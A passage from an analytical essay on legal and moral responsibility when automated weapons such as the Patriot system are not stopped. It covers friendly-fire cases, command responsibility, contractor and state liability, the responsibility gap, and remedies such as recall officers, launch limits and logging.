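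Even a crew with full power to stop a weapon may not use it. The Patriot, an American air defence system, has two main modes. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), it fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. Patriots still shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people.

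The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The Register (2004) quotes the British defence ministry's finding that the Patriot had wrongly identified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed the missile was heading for them. By the ministry's account, they had about one minute to decide, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

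US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, the command also found that the firing crew had acted in perceived self-defence and followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

Commanders then had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a missile was fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under his command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for the false target, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

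The standby order was a reasonable attempt at a safeguard, but it relied on an officer remembering what an ordinary command would do in automatic mode. Hawley notes that the officer either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot in the heat of the moment.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles but poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That makes sense in a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

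With so many friendly aircraft in the air, many of the alarms would be false even if the system were very accurate. If it mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles. A crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

The board also found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in training exercises, and that weak links to other units could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". It recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

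Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led its study of the accidents, is less confident that people can supervise such a system. Operators have little to do for hours, lose track of the situation, and then have to understand it and intervene within a minute. He considers reliable supervision of complex automation "an unreasonable performance expectation". He argues that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

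Training had made this worse. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had spent 12 years focusing on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. In 1992, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automation. After the accidents, the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications, but he reports that crews made similar mistakes in later tests when events did not follow the script.

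After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. The order stopped the accidents, and no Patriot fired again during the war. It also effectively removed them from missile defence, because permission would often have arrived too late to intercept a ballistic missile, but luckily there were no more to intercept.

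### Operators and commanders

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubted that they knew they had fired at an F/A-18. The officer had seconds to interpret evidence that the board judged with hindsight.

Operators are easy to blame because they are the last people who could have acted. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. But a crew that heard about the refugees, had a working link and still let the munition continue would have a very weak defence.

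US military law can punish a failure to stop a system as dereliction of duty. Prosecutors have to show that someone had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. The duty can come from an order, a regulation or the custom of the service. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate care", but that is a general standard. A prosecutor would have an easier case if a unit's orders required the crew to send an abort command within, say, 30 seconds of a report about civilians.

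War crimes are harder to prove than dereliction because most require intent, or at least recklessness. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime because it concluded that the attack was unintentional.

A commander may be directly responsible for ordering an unlawful launch. He can also be responsible for the crimes of his subordinates, under a doctrine known as command responsibility. In the statute of the International Criminal Court, it has three main conditions for a military commander:

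- He had effective command and control over the people who committed the crime. International judges have described effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish it.
- He knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
- He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent it, stop it or report it for investigation.

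The doctrine of command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly. A munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so if its crew made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for which the commander could answer. The doctrine also concerns control over people, so a jammed link is not quite a loss of effective control. The commander still controls the crew, even though the crew can do nothing about the munition.

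Command responsibility would apply more readily if a commander knew that his crews habitually ignored reports about civilians and he did nothing to stop them. The crews' conduct might be criminal, and he could have ended it with an order. The doctrine is for commanders who tolerate crimes, but most failures to recall a munition will be accidents.

### Approving officials and manufacturers

The officials who approve a weapon are responsible for more of its risks than any single crew, because a receiver left out of the design is missing on every flight. Under the directive, part of which Danzin reproduces in *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, officials fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review must first verify that its controls, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to let commanders and operators use it lawfully and with appropriate care. If they approved a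 weapon after tests had shown that its abort function failed half the time, they would struggle to justify the decision.

The obstacle is the distance between their decision and the harm. The munition might hit the bus four years after the approval, in a country no test covered, and under a commander the officials never met. By then, all three could have left their posts. They did not order the attack, and they are very unlikely to face charges unless they knew of a serious defect.

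Lawsuits are not much more promising. When someone sues federal officials over their work, US law generally makes the government the defendant instead, then exempts it from liability for many policy choices. The directive adopts the principle that Pentagon personnel remain "responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". This is welcome, but it covers a great many people without dividing the responsibility among them.

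American manufacturers have strong protection from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot sued over an escape hatch that opened outwards and could not open against water pressure after a crash. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

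A manufacturer that left out a receiver because the Army's specification did not include one would probably meet the first two conditions. The third gives it a reason to pass on what it knows. If its engineers had seen the munition mistake harvesters for armoured vehicles and kept quiet, it could lose the defence. If it lied about test results to get paid, the government could also sue it for fraud.

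Foreign victims face a further obstacle because US law bars suits over the armed forces' combatant activities in wartime. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Families sued the United States and the companies that had made parts of the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, extending the law's protection to the companies.

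There are good reasons to give suppliers some protection from lawsuits. The government decides how much risk to accept in a weapon, and suppliers that faced unlimited claims would charge more or refuse to build it. But if nobody can sue the supplier, and the government is also immune, neither has to pay for harm caused by a missing stop function. The government could at least write contracts that penalize the supplier when a stop function fails.

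### The state

The state is the strongest candidate to answer for a system that is not stopped, because it is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do in that role. A party to a war that violates Additional Protocol I must pay compensation if the case demands it, and the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare has a similar rule. State responsibility also covers failures to act, and does not require investigators to find one guilty person.

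A state cannot defend itself by saying that its regulations gave nobody the job of recalling the munition. The Lieber Institute notes that under the international rules on state responsibility, domestic law cannot excuse a breach of international law. A state also cannot defend itself by citing a contract that let a supplier leave out the receiver.

If the launch was reasonable and nobody could have stopped the munition, a mistaken strike may not be a violation, and the state may owe nothing. Even after a clear violation, the victims may have nowhere to take their claim. Foreign courts usually grant states immunity for what their armed forces do in war, and the International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

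Iran did take the United States to that court over the airliner. The two governments settled in 1996, nearly eight years after the shootdown. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, about $249,000 per victim, without admitting legal liability. Families without a government willing to press their case for so long would probably have received much less.

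The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even if no individual acted wilfully. This would help victims most and give governments a financial reason to fit stop functions. But a payment from the national budget may not change how a particular unit or procurement office behaves, so individual duties still matter.

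### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think autonomous weapons create a deeper problem. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict. If they lacked enough control, blaming them is unjust, and blaming the machine makes no sense.

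In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for each death. In his view, the programmers are not responsible if they warned of the machine's limits or could not foresee its choice, and the commander is not responsible if the machine's autonomy means that his orders did not determine the target. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons is unethical.

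The best reply to Matthias is that the commander is responsible for taking the risk, even if he did not choose the bus as a target. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is not excused because he did not know which child it would bite. The law supports this reply if the ICRC is right that using a weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict is like "blind firing" and therefore unlawful. The commander would then be guilty because he could not predict the weapon's effects, which Matthias's argument treats as an excuse.

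In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller discussed weapons that are usually predictable but occasionally go wrong. They compared them to bridges, for which regulators decide how reliable the structure must be. If a weapon meets a sensible standard and still kills someone, perhaps nobody is to blame. Otherwise, investigators can look for whoever set the standard too low, built the weapon badly or used it wrongly.

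Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that a high-ranking person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This ensures there is someone to punish, and might make that person very careful about approving the weapon. But punishing someone for an accident he could not have prevented looks like scapegoating, even if he agreed to it. It is fairer for him to accept responsibility for specific tasks, such as making sure someone is always available to stop the weapon.

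Together, these replies answer most of Sparrow's argument as it applies to current weapons, many of which do not learn after launch. His objection would be stronger against a future machine that set its own goals.

### A duty that nobody has

Failures to stop a weapon raise a narrower problem, which does not depend on learning or unpredictability, because the munition may do exactly what its designers expected while the people around it fail to act. The law normally blames people for an omission only if they had a duty to act. A stranger who watches someone drown often commits no crime, but a lifeguard on duty may well commit one. If an army has not given anyone the duty to stop its munitions, everyone involved may plausibly say that it was someone else's job.

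To stop a munition before it strikes civilians, someone has to know that they are there, know that the munition is searching the area, and have the means to stop it. For example, a patrol might report refugees to brigade headquarters, but the duty officer there might not know that a munition is in the air, and so would not know to stop it.

| | Knows about the civilians | Knows where the munition is | Can send an order to it |
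|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Yes | No | No |
| Duty officer at headquarters | Yes | No | No |
| Munition crew | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unit commander | No | Yes | Yes, through the crew |

Nobody had all three, so nobody may have broken the duty to cancel, even though the brigade as a whole had everything it needed to save the people on the bus. Matthias's gap comes from how the machine works and may be hard to close, but an army can close this one with an order that makes somebody responsible for putting the two reports together.

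### Three versions of the same accident

In each version, civilians enter the search area 10 minutes after launch, the patrol's report reaches headquarters at minute 15, and no other safeguard stops the munition before it hits the bus at minute 31.

**Nobody gives the order.** The duty officer logs the report and goes back to other work. The munition flies for another 16 minutes, or 32 km, with a working radio link that nobody uses. The crew is probably blameless, since they had no reason to think anything had changed. If the duty officer's instructions told him to forward such reports to every unit with weapons in the air, he neglected his duty. If they did not, the fault lies with whoever organised the headquarters, and identifying that person might take a long investigation. The state has the weakest defence, because its forces had the information and the means to stop the attack.

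**The order is jammed.** The report gets through, and from minute 18.5 the crew sends a stop order every second for 12.5 minutes. All 750 attempts fail. The crew and the commander have done everything feasible to cancel, so investigators then have to examine the decision to launch. If intelligence had located a jammer beside the village and the commander launched anyway, he may have failed to take precautions. If the jammer had arrived only that morning, he has a good defence.

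In this version, the ten-minute permission timer from the earlier example could have ended the search at minute 28, three minutes before the strike. A commander who had switched off the timer would need a good reason. If the army had never fitted one, the officials who approved the munition would have to explain why.

Jamming is a lawful method of war, so the enemy is unlikely to bear legal responsibility just for jamming. The launching side may well blame the enemy anyway, as with drones that stray into neighbouring countries.

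**There is no stop function.** The crew learns of the refugees at minute 18 and can do nothing for 13 minutes. Nobody breaches the duty to cancel the attack, because the weapon gives them no way to do so. If the commander could have used a recallable munition from his depot, choosing this one may have been unlawful. If he had only this kind, he could still have decided against launching over a road that refugees might use.

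Otherwise, the most important decision was to leave out the receiver, perhaps to save money or weight. The manufacturer followed its specification, and the approving officials may have followed their rules. This case is the most likely to end with no individual to blame, although it may have been the easiest to foresee.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Order never given | Order jammed | No stop function |
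|---|---|---|---|
| Named recall officer | Prevents many accidents | Little effect | No effect after launch |
| Launch limits | Shorten the danger | Shorten the danger | Best protection available |
| Logs | Show who knew what, and when | Show that the crew tried | Show what the commander knew at launch |
| Incident reporting | Reveals where messages get stuck | Reveals where links fail | Shows what the missing receiver costs |

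A named recall officer would fill the gap in the table of who knew what. This officer would be on duty whenever the brigade had munitions in the air, see where they were, receive all reports about civilians, and have the authority to stop any of the munitions. The crew must keep its own power to abort. The officer also needs the means to do the job. Without a live map, for example, the officer would be another crumple zone, blamed for failures they could not prevent.

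The workload limits how many munitions one officer can cover. If 20 munitions are in the air at any time and each flies for 40 minutes, the brigade launches 30 an hour. If one flight in ten brings a report that needs a decision, and each decision takes three minutes on average, the officer has nine minutes of work an hour, which one person can manage easily.

With 100 munitions in the air, the officer's work rises to 45 minutes an hour. Because reports arrive unevenly, they can queue even though the officer is free for the other 15 minutes. If reports arrive at random and decision times vary widely, a simple queueing model gives an average wait of nine minutes before the officer looks at a report. A munition flies 18 km in that time. A second officer would cut the average wait to about 30 seconds, which would justify the extra salary.

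Launch limits matter most where nobody can recall the munition. Suppose civilians enter an area at random, once every five hours on average. The chance that they arrive during a 40-minute flight is about 12.5%, and during a ten-minute flight about 3%. A rule could allow ten minutes over farmland and the full 40 over open sea. A munition flies only 20 km in ten minutes, so the rule would sometimes put a real target out of reach. That would give armies a military reason to buy munitions with a receiver, which can be recalled and so would be exempt. But the limit should apply to these munitions too where the enemy is likely to jam the link.

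Logs prevent few accidents directly, but they make it much easier to assign responsibility fairly. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish exactly what went wrong in the Patriot accidents. The target-selection records in the Senate committee's draft defence bill, which Liang described, would help explain why the munition selected the bus, but not why nobody stopped it.

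To establish who is responsible when a munition is not stopped, the control station should record when each report about civilians arrived, who opened it, when the crew sent a stop order and whether the munition acknowledged it. The station is a better place for these records than the munition, which may destroy itself. Some operators will dislike the surveillance, but they could also use the records to prove that they sent a stop order.

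Incident reporting, for example to the repository in the same bill, works only if people are willing to admit mistakes, and fear of punishment discourages them. The US Air Force addresses this problem by running two separate investigations of aircraft accidents. Witnesses can speak frankly to the safety investigators because the Air Force may not use those statements to discipline them. The other investigation collects evidence for legal purposes and for the public. Autonomous weapons need the same separation, because otherwise crews will report only the failures they cannot hide.

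Near misses are particularly useful because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports that Patriots in automatic mode nearly fired on friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, the Army was confident in the system, so it cut crew training and assigned less experienced operators. The Army had 12 years to investigate those reports before a Patriot shot down the Tornado.
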